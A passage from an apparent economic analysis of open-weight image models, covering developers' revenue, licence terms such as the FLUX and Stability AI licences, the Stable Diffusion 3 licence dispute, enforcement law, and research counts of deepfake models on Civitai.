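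Developers can also charge for service. According to Sacra's *Stability AI prioritizes services over exclusivity*, Stability AI sells convenience, speed and business terms such as legal protection and support to customers who could run the models themselves for free. With Nvidia, it made versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 that run up to 2.3 times as fast and need 40% less memory. These services are worth paying for, but Stability AI has to compete with every host that has good engineers.

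### Other people own the improvements

Developers of open-weight models get a great deal of free work from outsiders, but they have no special right to it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads on Hugging Face, describes a new layer of intermediaries between developers and users. These intermediaries shrink base models to run on cheaper hardware, or adapt them for artistic use.

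Hosting companies such as Runware, which supports more than 400,000 models, including community ones, can charge for a picture made with a hobbyist's LoRA on a free base model. If the base model has a permissive licence, neither Runware nor the hobbyist has to pay its developer. Pony and Illustrious, both descended from SDXL, are the clearest examples of how extensively others can build on a free base model.

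Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, point out that volunteers often improve ordinary open-source software itself, while people who fine-tune a model improve their own copy. The developer can still see from these copies what users want and use that knowledge in its next model, as Alibaba did with its Qwen editing models.

However, rivals can read the same LoRA pages, and the developer sees only what people choose to publish, which is a small part of what they make. The owner of a closed model receives every request its customers send. Azoulay and colleagues include this kind of information among the six complementary assets that they expect to protect the leading AI firms, because a model that more people use can improve faster. A developer whose users run the model at home misses most of this information.

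### Customers pay whoever runs the app

Most people who want a picture do not want to install a model, so they look for an app that will generate the picture and pay the company behind the app.

The best-known early example is Lensa, a photo app from Prisma Labs that began using Stable Diffusion in late 2022 to turn selfies into sets of stylised portraits, at a few dollars a set. Sensor Tower, an app-analytics firm, estimated that users spent roughly $8 million in the app in the first five days of December 2022. That was about thirteen times the $600,000 or so that the computing for Stable Diffusion 1's final training run would have cost. The licence allowed commercial use without a fee, so Prisma Labs owed the model's developers nothing.

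Computing probably accounted for only a small part of the price. If Lensa trained a DreamBooth model for each customer, five minutes on an A100 would cost about 17 cents at two dollars an hour, and generating fifty pictures at 8 seconds each would add another 22 cents. The app stores may well have earned more than the GPU owners. At a 30% commission, Apple and Google would have received $2.4 million of the $8 million, although neither had helped to train the model. Distribution was the complementary asset here, as Teece's account predicts.

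Hosts can also grow large on other companies' models. Press reports in 2025 put fal's annual recurring revenue at more than $95 million by mid-year. Sacra's *Black Forest Labs* estimates that Black Forest Labs had reached $96 million by August 2025. A host that trains few models of its own was therefore earning about as much as the best-known specialist laboratory. The comparison is loose because fal also sells video and closed models, and it pays for GPUs and, in some cases, for the right to offer a model.

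A developer can build an app itself. AI as Normal Technology's *Up the Stack*, an August 2026 analysis of the whole AI industry, argues that laboratories are more likely to find lasting profit in products and close work with business customers than in models. Midjourney built its own product from the start.

Midjourney kept its weights private, whereas a developer that releases its weights and then opens an app has to compete with every other app built on the same model. The developer may be worse at design and marketing than these rivals. It also has to compete with companies that already have customers, such as OpenAI, which includes image generation in its $20 monthly subscription, according to Sacra.

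Adobe's use of FLUX is a better sign for developers. Adobe offers FLUX.1 Kontext [pro] inside a test version of Photoshop and has a contract with Black Forest Labs. As expected, Adobe's customers pay Adobe, but some of that money reaches the developer. The [pro] version is closed, so Adobe could not have downloaded it.

### A lead does not last

The developer of a free model has little time to find something to sell before another company releases a model that is about as good. Since November 2025, developers have released at least seven strong open-weight models.

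Some of these companies benefit when image models are cheap. Joel Spolsky, a programmer and writer, described the strategy in 2002, as Open Signal recounts. A company tries to make the products people use alongside its own cheap and plentiful, because this raises demand for what it sells. This is usually called commoditising the complement. Free image models raise demand for graphics cards and cloud computing, just as cheap petrol raises demand for cars.

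A Letter a Day, a newsletter, applies the idea to Nvidia and puts Nvidia's investment in open-weight research at $26 billion. Most of that is unrelated to images, but the full sum would pay for 2,600 models at $10 million each. Microsoft (2026), which rents out computing power, hosts an open letter that urges the United States to build "a strong, open ecosystem" of AI models. The letter's case for competition and wider access may be right, but a specialist laboratory cannot match a company that can give a comparable model away indefinitely.

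Large technology companies do not always continue to release their weights. Azoulay and colleagues suggested that the best hope for open-source AI might be a single "rogue" technology giant that used openness to compete against the others, and they had Meta in mind. But Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 without downloadable weights, and Alibaba has also begun to withhold some of its best models. If more companies did this, a specialist's free model would have fewer free competitors, but enough companies still publish weights that a developer would be unwise to count on it.

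Customers may also stay with a model that has lost its lead because they have learned how to use it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this mathematically. A developer sets a licence fee and decides how open its model will be. A second company adapts the model for its own customers and gains experience that makes the same model cheaper to adapt next time. A rival developer then enters the market. Openness encourages use by making the original model easier to adapt, but published tools and methods also make it easier to move to the rival.

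The best strategy depends on how much the experience is worth:

- When it is worth little, the developer does best to publish everything, charge a high fee and accept that the customer will leave.
- When it is worth more, the developer keeps the high fee but holds some information back, so that moving is harder.
- When it is worth a great deal, the developer lowers the fee and becomes more open again, though not fully. The customer then uses the model heavily, gains experience and stays, and the developer earns its money later.

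In the version of the theory where openness brings the greatest reward, the developer still collects a fee, and it gives up some early income only because it expects to earn more later. Nobody pays a fee to use a model under Apache 2.0, so the theory supports partly open models with paid licences much better than it supports free ones.

Developers of image models may also find it harder to keep customers than Xu and colleagues assumed in their model. They found that a developer has more difficulty keeping customers who can apply their experience with its model to a rival's. A company that has trained a house style can usually do this, because it still has the training pictures and can cheaply train a new LoRA on them. Hobbyists who depend on other people's character LoRAs have more difficulty switching, but few of them pay the developer anything.

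### The next model still costs money

Suppose a new model costs $10 million, counting salaries, data and failed experiments as well as the final training run. If the developer earns a margin of $m$ on each picture after paying for computing, the number of pictures it must sell is

$$N = \frac{\$10{,}000{,}000}{m}$$

At a margin of 0.2 cents per picture, it would take 5 billion pictures to make $10 million. The table compares this with two more generous cases and shows how long each would take at Civitai's rate of 10 million pictures a day.

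| Case | Margin per picture | Pictures needed | Days at 10 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive hosting | 0.2 cents | 5 billion | 500 |
| Distilled FLUX.2 [klein] 4B at Black Forest Labs' price | about 1.34 cents | about 750 million | 75 |
| Closed model sold for 3 cents, with 1 cent of computing | 2 cents | 500 million | 50 |

A developer that sold 51 million pictures, about five days of Civitai's output, would earn $102,000 at the lowest margin, or about 1% of what the model cost. Recovering the full cost at that margin would take about 5 billion pictures, or 13.7 million a day if the model stays competitive for a year. At Runware's price the developer would have no margin and could not recover the cost at any volume.

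People do make that many pictures. If Stability AI had earned 0.2 cents on each of the 12.6 billion pictures in Everypixel Journal's 2023 estimate, it would have had about $25 million, enough for two and a half models at this price. With a quarter as many pictures, it would still have had more than $6 million. But most of the pictures were made in other companies' apps or on people's own computers, where Stability AI had no way to charge for them.

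The $10 million is an assumption, and some models may cost far less. Alibaba's team reported spending $628,000 on computing for Z-Image. If a whole project cost $1 million, a margin of 0.2 cents per picture would cover it after 500 million pictures. But at that cost, more companies can afford to release a good model for free, which shortens the time a developer can charge for its own.

Investors can cover the gap for a while. Black Forest Labs has raised more than $450 million in total, according to Sacra, which is enough for many training runs. But investors provided that money because they expect the company to become profitable.

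### What developers get in return

Besides any sales of pictures, developers who release free weights receive work they would otherwise have to pay for. Outsiders brought both LoRA and ControlNet to Stable Diffusion. Thousands of people also find faults in a free model within days, while a closed developer has to find them itself or wait for customers to complain.

Some evidence suggests that openness attracts this kind of work. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) found that research activity rose after a company opened an advanced language model. A study described in ProMarket found that outside contributions to open-source AI projects rose after a new company began contributing, and stayed higher over the following year. These were software projects, where the company and the volunteers work on the same code, so the effect may be weaker for model weights, which each person modifies separately.

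Openness can also bring staff and customers. Researchers like to publish work that others will use, and Azoulay and colleagues list competition for scarce talent among the reasons a large company might choose openness. For a small company, a famous free model is cheap advertising. Sacra describes firms trying FLUX's [dev] weights on their own data before buying a commercial licence. Without users for its model, an unknown laboratory in Freiburg would have found it much harder to get a meeting with Adobe.

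Jamison and Yu tried to measure what companies gain by opening their models. They combined data from Hugging Face with developers' own documentation and estimated how openness affects the choices of people who build applications. The immediate benefits were less than half the immediate costs. They conclude that companies must be opening their models for the long run, because what they learn from outside developers improves the next model and brings in more users later.

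The finding on short-term returns fits the rest of the evidence well. The long-run benefit is less certain because Jamison and Yu infer it. They assume that companies choose the most profitable degree of openness. They then set the costs so that their model matches what companies did, and attribute whatever short-term returns cannot explain to long-run benefits. If some companies opened their models by mistake or to please investors, the calculation would still show a large long-run benefit. Their examples of developers also include Meta and Alibaba, which can earn back the cost in other businesses, whereas a specialist laboratory may run out of money before it sees any long-run benefit.

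### What a closed laboratory would have earned

Whether openness costs a developer money depends on what it would have earned by keeping the weights closed. The number of free users is a poor measure of lost revenue, because most of them would not have paid. Someone who makes 5,000 anime pictures a month at home would probably have made none at 3 cents each, or $150 a month.

Usage data are better for language models than for image models, so they allow a rough comparison between open and closed models. The Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* reports that closed language models had about 80% of the use and 96% of the revenue, at six times the price of open ones. Open models have since become more popular. In June 2026 the investor Tomasz Tunguz put them at 69.1% of the volume on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many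 different models. If closed models still cost six times as much, they would earn about 73% of the revenue from 31% of the use. The revenue from open models also goes first to the companies that host them.

An open developer would not necessarily have earned six times as much by closing its model. Habibi found that companies are less likely to open a language model the further it is ahead of its rivals, so closed models are often the ones that could command a high price anyway. Some of the difference also comes from trust. The Linux Foundation mentions contractual assurances that open alternatives may not offer, and engineering teams that wrongly assume open models are less safe. A small laboratory with a closed model would not automatically be trusted as much as OpenAI.

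At the margins in the table above, a developer earns 2 cents a picture from a closed model and 0.2 cents from an open one it hosts. After opening the weights, it would have to sell ten times as many pictures to earn as much, but most of the extra use goes to other companies' servers. Licence fees, contracts and sales of a better closed model can make up the difference, but sales of pictures from the open model almost certainly cannot.

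A developer loses little by releasing the weights of a model that is clearly behind its competitors. SDXL would have been a weak closed product in 2023. People preferred Midjourney's pictures about three times out of four, Stability AI had no app with millions of users to sell it through, and without LoRAs and ControlNets the model would have had few advantages. Stability AI probably gave up little income by publishing it, and gained a reputation that it could not have bought.

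The closed [pro] version of FLUX.1 led Artificial Analysis' list in August 2024, but voters would still have chosen the open [dev] version over it about 43% of the time. With the top-ranked model, Black Forest Labs could have charged for every version. Instead, it kept [pro] closed and gave away [dev], which was nearly as good. This brought publicity but also gave some customers a reason not to buy.

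## Licences as a way to charge

A developer can publish weights and still charge some of the people who use them. Black Forest Labs does this with FLUX.2 [dev], which anyone can download but businesses must pay to use. The licence cannot stop anyone from copying or running the file, but it makes unpaid business use a breach of contract and possibly of copyright. Hobbyists at home have little reason to care about this, but a software company does, because its customers and future buyers may ask which models its product contains. Licence fees therefore come mostly from businesses, and the developer has to decide which of them should pay.

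### What the main licences allow

When a developer releases weights under Apache 2.0, anyone may use, change, sell and share them without paying the developer, as long as copies carry the licence text and the existing notices. The permission is irrevocable, so a developer that changes its mind can only put later models under different terms.

The first Stable Diffusion was released under the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, which allows free use except for a list of forbidden purposes. Users may not, for example, use it to exploit minors, harass people, give medical advice or predict whether someone will commit a crime. Anyone who shares the model or a modified version must pass on the same restrictions. Commercial use is also free, so the licence lets the developer limit how people use the model but brings in no money.

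Stability AI's Community License, introduced in July 2024, makes research, private use and business use free until a company's annual revenue passes $1 million, after which the company needs a paid enterprise licence for commercial use. All its revenue counts, including revenue unrelated to the model. A dental practice that takes in $1.2 million a year would need to pay even if it used Stable Diffusion 3.5 only for its posters. Users own the pictures they generate but may not use them to train a competing foundation model.

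The threshold exempts customers who would bring in little money and be expensive to pursue. It also lets young companies build on the model before they can afford a fee, in the hope that some of them will grow. But a company about to cross the threshold has good reason to look at free alternatives before paying.

Black Forest Labs offers FLUX.2 [dev] and the 9-billion-parameter [klein] under a stricter licence with no such threshold, the *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1*. Under it, people may run, modify and share the models for research, study and hobby projects, and charities may use them for their work. Companies may test the models but not use them in production. Running a model to earn money requires a separate licence. So does offering it to the public in a free app, because any use that affects end users falls outside the non-commercial terms.

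A freelance illustrator who earns $40,000 a year could use Stable Diffusion 3.5 for free, while the cheapest standard licence for a FLUX [dev] model cost $999 a month in September 2025. That is $11,988 a year, or 30% of the illustrator's income.

The rules on pictures are harder to follow. Black Forest Labs claims no ownership of them and lets people use them for any purpose, including commercial ones, unless another clause forbids it. Users may not train a model that competes with FLUX on the pictures. A later clause also bans commercial use of the model "or any data produced by the FLUX Model", which could easily include pictures. Under the most natural reading, someone who made a picture as a hobby may later sell it, but someone who runs the model for a paying client needs a licence.

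Other companies have read the terms differently. invideo says the pictures can be used commercially and only commercial deployment of the model requires payment. SceneWorks' *flux2 klein 9b mlx*, a copy of the 9B model converted for Apple computers, comes with a note that generated images remain non-commercial. A cautious business would buy a licence, and Black Forest Labs probably gains some sales from the uncertainty.

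| Licence | Example | Who has to pay | Use of pictures | Modified versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | FLUX.2 [klein] 4B | Nobody | Any | Maker can choose the terms |
| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M | Stable Diffusion 1 | Nobody | Any, apart from the forbidden uses | Must carry the same restrictions |
| Stability AI Community License | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Businesses with more than $1 million in annual revenue | Commercial use allowed, but not training a competing foundation model | Same threshold applies |
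| FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1 | FLUX.2 [klein] 9B | Anyone who uses the model commercially | Commercial use allowed with exceptions, but not training a competing model | Non-commercial only |

Black Forest Labs introduced another licence, the FLUX Kommunity License, in October 2026 for FLUX 3 Image Klein. The company also includes the model in all its paid licence plans, so the free terms evidently do not cover every business use. It had released its previous small model, the 4B [klein], under Apache 2.0, so the new licence is a step towards charging for small models too.

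None of these licences except Apache 2.0 makes a model open-source, even in the loose sense. ScanCode LicenseDB's *FLUX.1 [dev] Non-Commercial License*, an entry in a catalogue of software licences, classifies the earlier FLUX terms as "Proprietary Free".

### The dispute over Stable Diffusion 3 Medium

Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on 12 June 2024, after announcing the model in February. Anyone could download it for free, but commercial use required a licence. People and firms with less than $1 million in annual revenue could buy a Creator License for $20 a month, which covered up to 6,000 pictures a month, or a third of a cent per picture at full use. Larger firms had to negotiate an enterprise licence. SDXL, the model hobbyists were already using, was free for commercial work.

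The price was low, but the release went badly. Within hours, people were posting generated pictures of women lying on grass with tangled or missing limbs. SDXL handled this subject better. Many users blamed the problem on Stability AI filtering too many pictures of bodies out of the training data.

People who made variants also objected that they could not tell how much control Stability AI would have over their work. They worried that if they stopped paying, they would have to delete fine-tuned models they had spent months and their own money on. Some also wanted to train other models on pictures generated with Stable Diffusion 3, and did not know whether the licence would apply to those models too.

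About a week after Stable Diffusion 3 was released, Civitai temporarily banned all models based on it, as well as models trained on images it had generated. Civitai said it understood the licence to give Stability AI too much power over such models, and that its own lawyers would review the terms. The ban cut Stable Diffusion 3 off from the largest site for sharing LoRAs. People could still publish LoRAs on Hugging Face, but they had little reason to spend weeks making one that most hobbyists would never see.

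Stability AI replaced the terms on 5 July, just over three weeks after the release. It admitted that the model had not met the community's expectations and that the licence had caused confusion and concern. The new Community License dropped the $20 fee and the limit on pictures for anyone below $1 million in revenue. Stability AI also said it would improve the model, and promised not to ask law-abiding users to delete their pictures or fine-tuned models, even if they stopped paying. Civitai later readmitted models based on Stable Diffusion 3.

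Downloads of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium remained tiny compared with SDXL's even after the new terms. FLUX.1 came out on 1 August, less than four weeks after the terms changed, and drew better hands and bodies. Stability AI did not release its own improved version, Stable Diffusion 3.5, until October.

The episode shows that people who make variants of a model can force its developer to change the licence quickly. They had provided much of the value of Stability AI's earlier models for free, and they could stop doing so. The episode is weaker evidence that the licence caused the model to fail, because its images were also poor.

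FLUX.1 [dev] also had a non-commercial licence, yet makers of variants adopted it within months. The current FLUX terms are in some ways harsher than those that upset people in 2024. Black Forest Labs can end the free licence at any time by giving notice, after which the user must stop using the model and everything derived from it. The company also bans training competing models on pictures the model generates. Hobbyists seem to accept strict terms when they badly want a model, and to object when they have a free one that is nearly as good or better.

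Licence terms matter more to people who put a lot of money into a variant. Someone who spends an hour training a LoRA risks about 50 cents if the terms change, while someone who fine-tunes on millions of pictures risks many thousands of dollars and will usually want to earn some of it back. AstraliteHeart, the maker of Pony, chose AuraFlow, which fal had released under Apache 2.0, as the base for the next version instead of Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX.1 [dev]. Chroma, a large community retraining of FLUX, started from the Apache-licensed [schnell] version, although it is distilled and therefore a worse starting point than [dev]. A restrictive licence can therefore leave a model with plenty of LoRAs but few big fine-tuned checkpoints of the kind that keep an old base model in use, as Pony and Illustrious do.

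### The price of a FLUX licence in 2025

Black Forest Labs began selling standard licences on its website in 2025. The Decoder's *Black Forest Labs opens its AI image model FLUX.1 context [dev]* reported a starting price of $999 a month. Black Forest Labs' *Overview & Pricing* (2025), from September, gives the full formula. The $999 covers up to 100,000 pictures a month, and each further picture costs one cent. For $n$ pictures above that limit, the monthly fee in dollars is

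$$F = 999 + 0.01\,(n - 100{,}000)$$

The licence fee covers one model. A new version costs extra, although customers who license several models at once get a discount. Businesses that make more than a million images a month have to talk to the sales team. Everyone else has to accept the standard terms and gets no technical support.

The licensee also pays for computing. FLUX.1 [dev] costs roughly 0.17 cents a picture to run, assuming 12 seconds per picture on an RTX 4090 rented at about 50 cents an hour. The table adds this to the 2025 licence fee and compares the total with Black Forest Labs' API price for FLUX 3 Image Klein, which started at 0.9 cents in October 2026.

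| Pictures a month | Licence fee | Fee per picture | Fee plus rented GPUs | Same number through the 2026 API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $999 | 5 cents | $1,032 | $180 |
| 100,000 | $999 | 1 cent | $1,166 | $900 |
| 1,000,000 | $9,999 | 1 cent | $11,666 | $9,000 |

The table shows how quickly the value of a licence can fall, but not what a customer would have paid in either year, because the two prices are thirteen months apart and apply to different models. At the 4 cents that Black Forest Labs charges for a picture from FLUX1.1 [pro], the 2025 licence paid for itself above about 26,000 pictures a month. At the newer API price it never does, because even the extra pictures cost one cent each before the cost of computing. A company would now pay the old fee only if it needed to keep its data on its own machines, use its own fine-tuned model or avoid depending on someone else's servers.

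Licence income has a big advantage for the developer over selling pictures, because the customer pays for the GPUs. At the minimum fee, about 835 businesses paying for a year would cover the cost of a model that took $10 million to develop. At the hosting margin of 0.2 cents a picture, the developer would have to sell 5 billion pictures to earn the same sum. Income from monthly subscriptions is also much easier to predict than income from pictures that customers can buy elsewhere at any time.

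Free models limit how much a developer can charge. Artificial Analysis' voters rate Alibaba's Apache-licensed Qwen-Image model from December 2025 about level with FLUX.2 [dev], so a company that only needs good pictures can get them for the cost of computing. Black Forest Labs has to sell something else with the licence, such as a model that follows reference pictures more closely, a smaller one that costs less to run, or help with fine-tuning. Companies that have already built a product around FLUX may also pay to avoid switching models.

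### Plans for different kinds of business

By late 2026 the single standard licence had become a set of plans. Black Forest Labs' *Frontier models you can customize* sorts customers mainly by what they do with the pictures:

- Builder is for small teams that make pictures for their own operations and marketing. It covers 10,000 pictures a month, ten users and one web domain, and excludes work for clients.
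- Platform is for software companies that offer image generation to their own users. It covers 100,000 pictures a month on one domain and adds FLUX.2 [dev] to the choice of models.
- Professional is for agencies. It also covers 100,000 pictures, on up to three domains. The price includes work for three named clients, and each further client costs extra.
- Enterprise has individually negotiated terms and covers all models, including new releases. Customers can combine weights with API access at a joint price.

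All four plans let customers fine-tune the models and make LoRAs. Black Forest Labs uses the plans' limits to try to charge more to customers who earn more from the same model. An advertising agency and an in-house marketing team might each make 8,000 pictures a month, at no cost to Black Forest Labs. But the agency sells its pictures and can pass the licence fee on to its clients. Charging by the number of clients lets Black Forest Labs get a share of that income without asking to see the agency's accounts.

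The Builder plan also partly addresses the problem with the 2025 price, which was the same whether a company made 5,000 pictures a month or 100,000.

Black Forest Labs also sells permission to train other models on pictures made with FLUX. Developers want these pictures because a strong model can produce millions of examples with exact captions, in any mix of subjects they choose. A company that builds software to spot damaged parcels, for instance, could generate thousands of pictures of crushed boxes instead of photographing them. Black Forest Labs limits the permission to the use agreed in the contract, which presumably lets it refuse buyers who would train a direct rival.

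A developer can sell permission to use its model's pictures for training only because the free licence forbids that use. FLUX.2 [klein] 4B and the older Qwen models are under Apache 2.0, so anyone can generate training pictures with them for free. Buyers therefore have reason to pay mainly when they need the quality of a restricted model or want written proof of their rights to show their own customers.

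### What a LoRA or checkpoint inherits

Black Forest Labs' non-commercial terms define a "derivative" as any modified version of the model or any work based on it, and apply every restriction on the original to derivatives too. People who make a variant can share it, but they must include the licence, state that the model has been changed and give recipients the same rights and limits. They cannot sell the variant, and any income connected with it is risky, because the licence covers only people who receive no "direct or indirect payment" from their use of the model.

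Hobbyists generally follow the labelling rule. sanrenti says that *Flux2 Klein 9B True V3*, a fine-tuned version of the 9B model, falls under the FLUX licence. Another repository, of add-ons for several base models, attaches Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev] Non-Commercial License* to the files made for FLUX.1 [dev].

A fine-tuned checkpoint clearly contains the base model, since most of its weights are the original ones with small changes. It is less clear that a LoRA does, because its file holds only the matrices $B$ and $A$ and none of the numbers in $W$. If copyright were the only basis for the developer's claim, a LoRA's maker could argue that the file copies nothing. In practice this argument helps users very little, because a LoRA does nothing without the base model, which a business needs permission to use anyway.

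A business may also need permission from the LoRA's maker, who can set conditions on its use. Someone who uses a hobbyist's LoRA on FLUX.2 [dev] for paid work therefore has to check both the base model's licence and the LoRA's terms. If the base model has an Apache licence, they only need to check the LoRA maker's terms, and the maker may keep the LoRA private, sell it or give it away.

Makers of fine-tuned models can sometimes charge hosts when the developer of the base model cannot. Stability AI released SDXL under an OpenRAIL licence with no fee, so hosts owe it nothing for running SDXL or models derived from it. AstraliteHeart released one such model, Pony Diffusion V6 XL, under terms that bar websites from running it in paid services without permission, with exceptions for Civitai and Hugging Face. Other hosts that wanted to charge for pictures made with Pony therefore needed permission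 from a hobbyist developer, but not from Stability AI, which had paid to train the base model.

Paying customers of Black Forest Labs have better rights to use their variants. The company's *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2026) let them build a model and its derivatives into an app for their own users, but require them to delete the model and all derivatives, including those they made themselves, when the licence ends. The company can also order a customer to delete a model during the licence. Makers feared this in the dispute over Stable Diffusion 3, but here it applies to businesses that agreed to it in a contract.

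The rule gives customers a strong reason to keep paying. A single LoRA is cheap to replace, but a company that spent weeks fine-tuning a whole model and testing it with its own customers would lose a lot of work.

### Buying the rights through another company

Many small businesses need neither the weights nor a licence of their own. The price of each picture from Black Forest Labs' API includes commercial rights, according to the company's *Can I use the API for a commercial application?* (2026). For the 9B [klein], Black Forest Labs' *Can I run or fine-tune FLUX.2 [klein] locally?* (2026) says businesses can either license the weights or call the API. A shop that makes 300 product pictures a month with FLUX 3 Image Klein would pay about $2.70 a month through the API.

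Other companies buy the rights from Black Forest Labs and resell them with their own software. Invoke, the company behind the InvokeAI program, sold studios a hosted version and charged an extra $30 a month per seat for commercial use of FLUX [dev]. Under Invoke's *Flux [dev] Model Commercial Use Terms* (2025), Black Forest Labs licensed the model to Invoke, and the customer's rights applied only while using Invoke's service. A studio with five artists would have paid $150 a month, compared with $999 for its own licence. The direct licence would have become cheaper at 34 seats, leaving aside the cost of running the model.

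Selling through a reseller suits both companies. The reseller collects small payments from many customers, which Black Forest Labs would find tedious, and the laboratory deals with only one firm. The standard licence does not allow customers to offer the model through their own API, because otherwise one company could pay $999 and supply everyone else. Businesses that want to do this must negotiate separately with Black Forest Labs, whose agreements with hosts presumably set a fee for each picture or a share of the income.

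### How a developer can enforce a licence

To download FLUX.2 [dev] from its gated page on Hugging Face, users must log in and accept the licence, which gives Black Forest Labs a record of who accepted it. But the licence lets people share copies for non-commercial purposes, and those copies don't have to be gated. SceneWorks offers the 9B [klein] without requiring users to log in or click to accept a licence. It includes the licence as a file, but many users will never open it.

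Paying customers have to report how much they use the model. Black Forest Labs can ask for figures such as the number of pictures and can require customers to install software that counts them. Its *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2025) already included both requirements. Without such software, the company depends largely on its customers' honesty. At the 2025 price, a customer who made a million pictures in a month but reported 100,000 would have saved $9,000.

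Limits on domains and clients are easier to check than limits on the number of pictures, because anyone can see which websites offer a FLUX-based generator, and agencies usually advertise their clients. This may be one reason the newer plans depend so much on domain and client limits.

It is hard to prove that a company used a model without any licence. A finished picture rarely shows which model made it, unless the file still contains its ComfyUI workflow. A published variant is easier to identify, because its weights closely match those of the base model. The hardest case is probably a small design firm that runs the model on its own computer and sends clients only the pictures.

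Large firms are the best customers for a licence because they check their own compliance. Their lawyers review the licences of the software they use, and a buyer or investor will usually ask for a list of those licences before closing a deal. An unlicensed model could delay a sale worth millions, so $11,988 a year is cheap by comparison. Suing a small firm would cost the licensor far more than the unpaid fee.

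The legal basis for these licences is uncertain because it is not settled whether copyright protects model weights. In the United States, copyright requires some human creativity. The Supreme Court held in *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991) that hard work alone was not enough to protect a telephone directory. People choose a model's training data and network design, but a program sets the weights. Developers can argue that their choices shape the weights, much as a photographer's choices shape a picture that the camera records. Critics can answer that nobody chose, or could have predicted, any particular weight.

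European law also protects some databases because of the money invested in them, whether or not they are creative. But the European Court of Justice decided in 2004, in a case about horse-racing fixtures, that only the cost of collecting and checking existing data counts, not the cost of creating new data. Training creates the weights, so this protection may not apply to them either.

If copyright covers weights, a developer can act against anyone who copies them outside the terms of the licence, including someone who never saw those terms. Otherwise, the developer has to rely on contract law, which binds only people who agreed to the terms. A customer who signed up for a paid plan would still owe the fee, and a company that clicked "accept" on Hugging Face probably would too.

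A 1996 American case, *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, comes close to this situation. ProCD sold a database of telephone listings on disc and charged businesses more than members of the public, who bought it for private use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the cheaper version and resold the listings online. The appeals court assumed that copyright did not protect the listings but enforced the licence, which had appeared on Zeidenberg's screen. The judge also noted that the contract would not bind someone who found the disc in the street.

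A company that downloads the 9B [klein] from an ungated copy is somewhat like the finder in *ProCD*, although the file comes with a licence. The FLUX terms apply to anyone who downloads or uses the model, but a court might not accept that a person agreed to them without being asked. Other American courts have been less willing than the one in *ProCD* to enforce such contracts. The lyrics website Genius claimed that Google had broken Genius's terms of service by copying song lyrics, but in 2022 a federal appeals court rejected the claim, ruling that copyright law displaced the contract.

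## Abuse, copyright and payment firms

A developer that cannot make a design studio pay for a licence has even less control over someone who wants to use the model to hurt people. Licence terms usually forbid harassment, but a person running the model at home can ignore them, and nobody else sees the pictures until they spread. The people shown in the pictures suffer most, but sharing sites and developers also face consequences, because payment firms, courts and lawmakers hold them responsible for some of what users do with free weights.

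### How many variants imitate real people

A deepfake is a realistic fake picture of an identifiable person. Abuse here means sexual pictures of real people who have not agreed to them, and any sexual picture of a child. Some deepfakes are harmless satire, and sexual pictures of invented adults are legal in many countries. Nobody can count abusive pictures directly, because people make them on private computers, so researchers count models and tags on the sharing sites.

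*Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) was the first large count of "not safe for work" (NSFW) and deepfake content on the site. The researchers collected the public records of all the models on Civitai in mid-December 2023 and of 2.74 million images. ChatGPT sorted the 500 most common tags for models and for images into themes, and two of the researchers corrected the results. About 17% of the models and 72% of the images had NSFW tags, while 23.5% of the models and 33% of the images had tags in the deepfake theme.

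The deepfake figures are almost certainly too high, because the theme included tags such as "realism" and "realistic", which people also put on lifelike pictures of invented people. The study's findings on how people use models are more useful. Users made 37% of the NSFW pictures with models that were not labelled NSFW, so a site that removes only labelled models would miss these.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) used a narrower test, based on the "Celebrity" tag that uploaders could give models on Civitai. Nearly all the models with that tag were made to produce lifelike pictures of a named person. The researchers found 34,439 of them, which were downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Uploads jumped in August 2024, the month FLUX.1 came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. One user had uploaded 975. More than 1,000 of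 the models had tags connected with Instagram, and one of the people imitated had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

Hawkins and colleagues hand-labelled 15,349 Stable Diffusion and FLUX variants from Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged 2,083 to be deepfake models, and 96% of these imitated women. None of the descriptions they examined mentioned consent. For ethical reasons they generated no images, so they do not know how many of the models produce convincing or sexual ones. About 15% of the "Celebrity" models also carried the tag "sexy", but this may be an undercount because the site's rules forbade sexual purposes, which gave makers a reason to hide them.

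Wagner and Cetinic instead counted the add-ons that Civitai itself flags as depicting real people, and found almost the same number, 33,804, or 15% of all add-ons on the site. Both counts depend on labels from the same site and period, so they support each other for Civitai at the end of 2024 but are little evidence about private groups or other sites. Using software to extract names from the titles, the researchers identified 16,078 different people. Actors were the most common profession, and adult performers were the second most common among the women.

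Among 40.6 million pictures tracked over two years, the share that Civitai rated above PG rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. That share includes pictures rated PG-13, which covers revealing clothes and violence, so it isn't a measure of pornography alone. Automatic classifiers also mark pictures of women as explicit too often, and in a sample of 40,636 pictures women outnumbered men by six to one.

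Some of the sexual content comes from ordinary captioning tools. Wagner and Cetinic could read the training captions of roughly 11,000 popular models, and more than 70% matched captioning software built on Danbooru, an anime image collection that uses many sexual terms. About half of the models with readable captions had at least one such term, and 5.6% had terms for sexualised drawings of children. A model maker who accepts the default settings may therefore introduce sexual associations unintentionally. The developers of a few popular programs could change much of this by editing a word list.

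### What share of demand this is

The number of models overstates demand for them. The table uses the Civitai part of Hawkins and colleagues' hand-labelled sample, which leaves out variants with fewer than 250 downloads.

| Base model | Deepfakes as a share of variants | Deepfakes as a share of downloads | Downloads per deepfake variant | Downloads per other variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 11% | 8.5% | 950 | 1,300 |
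| FLUX.1 | 35% | 21% | 665 | 1,367 |

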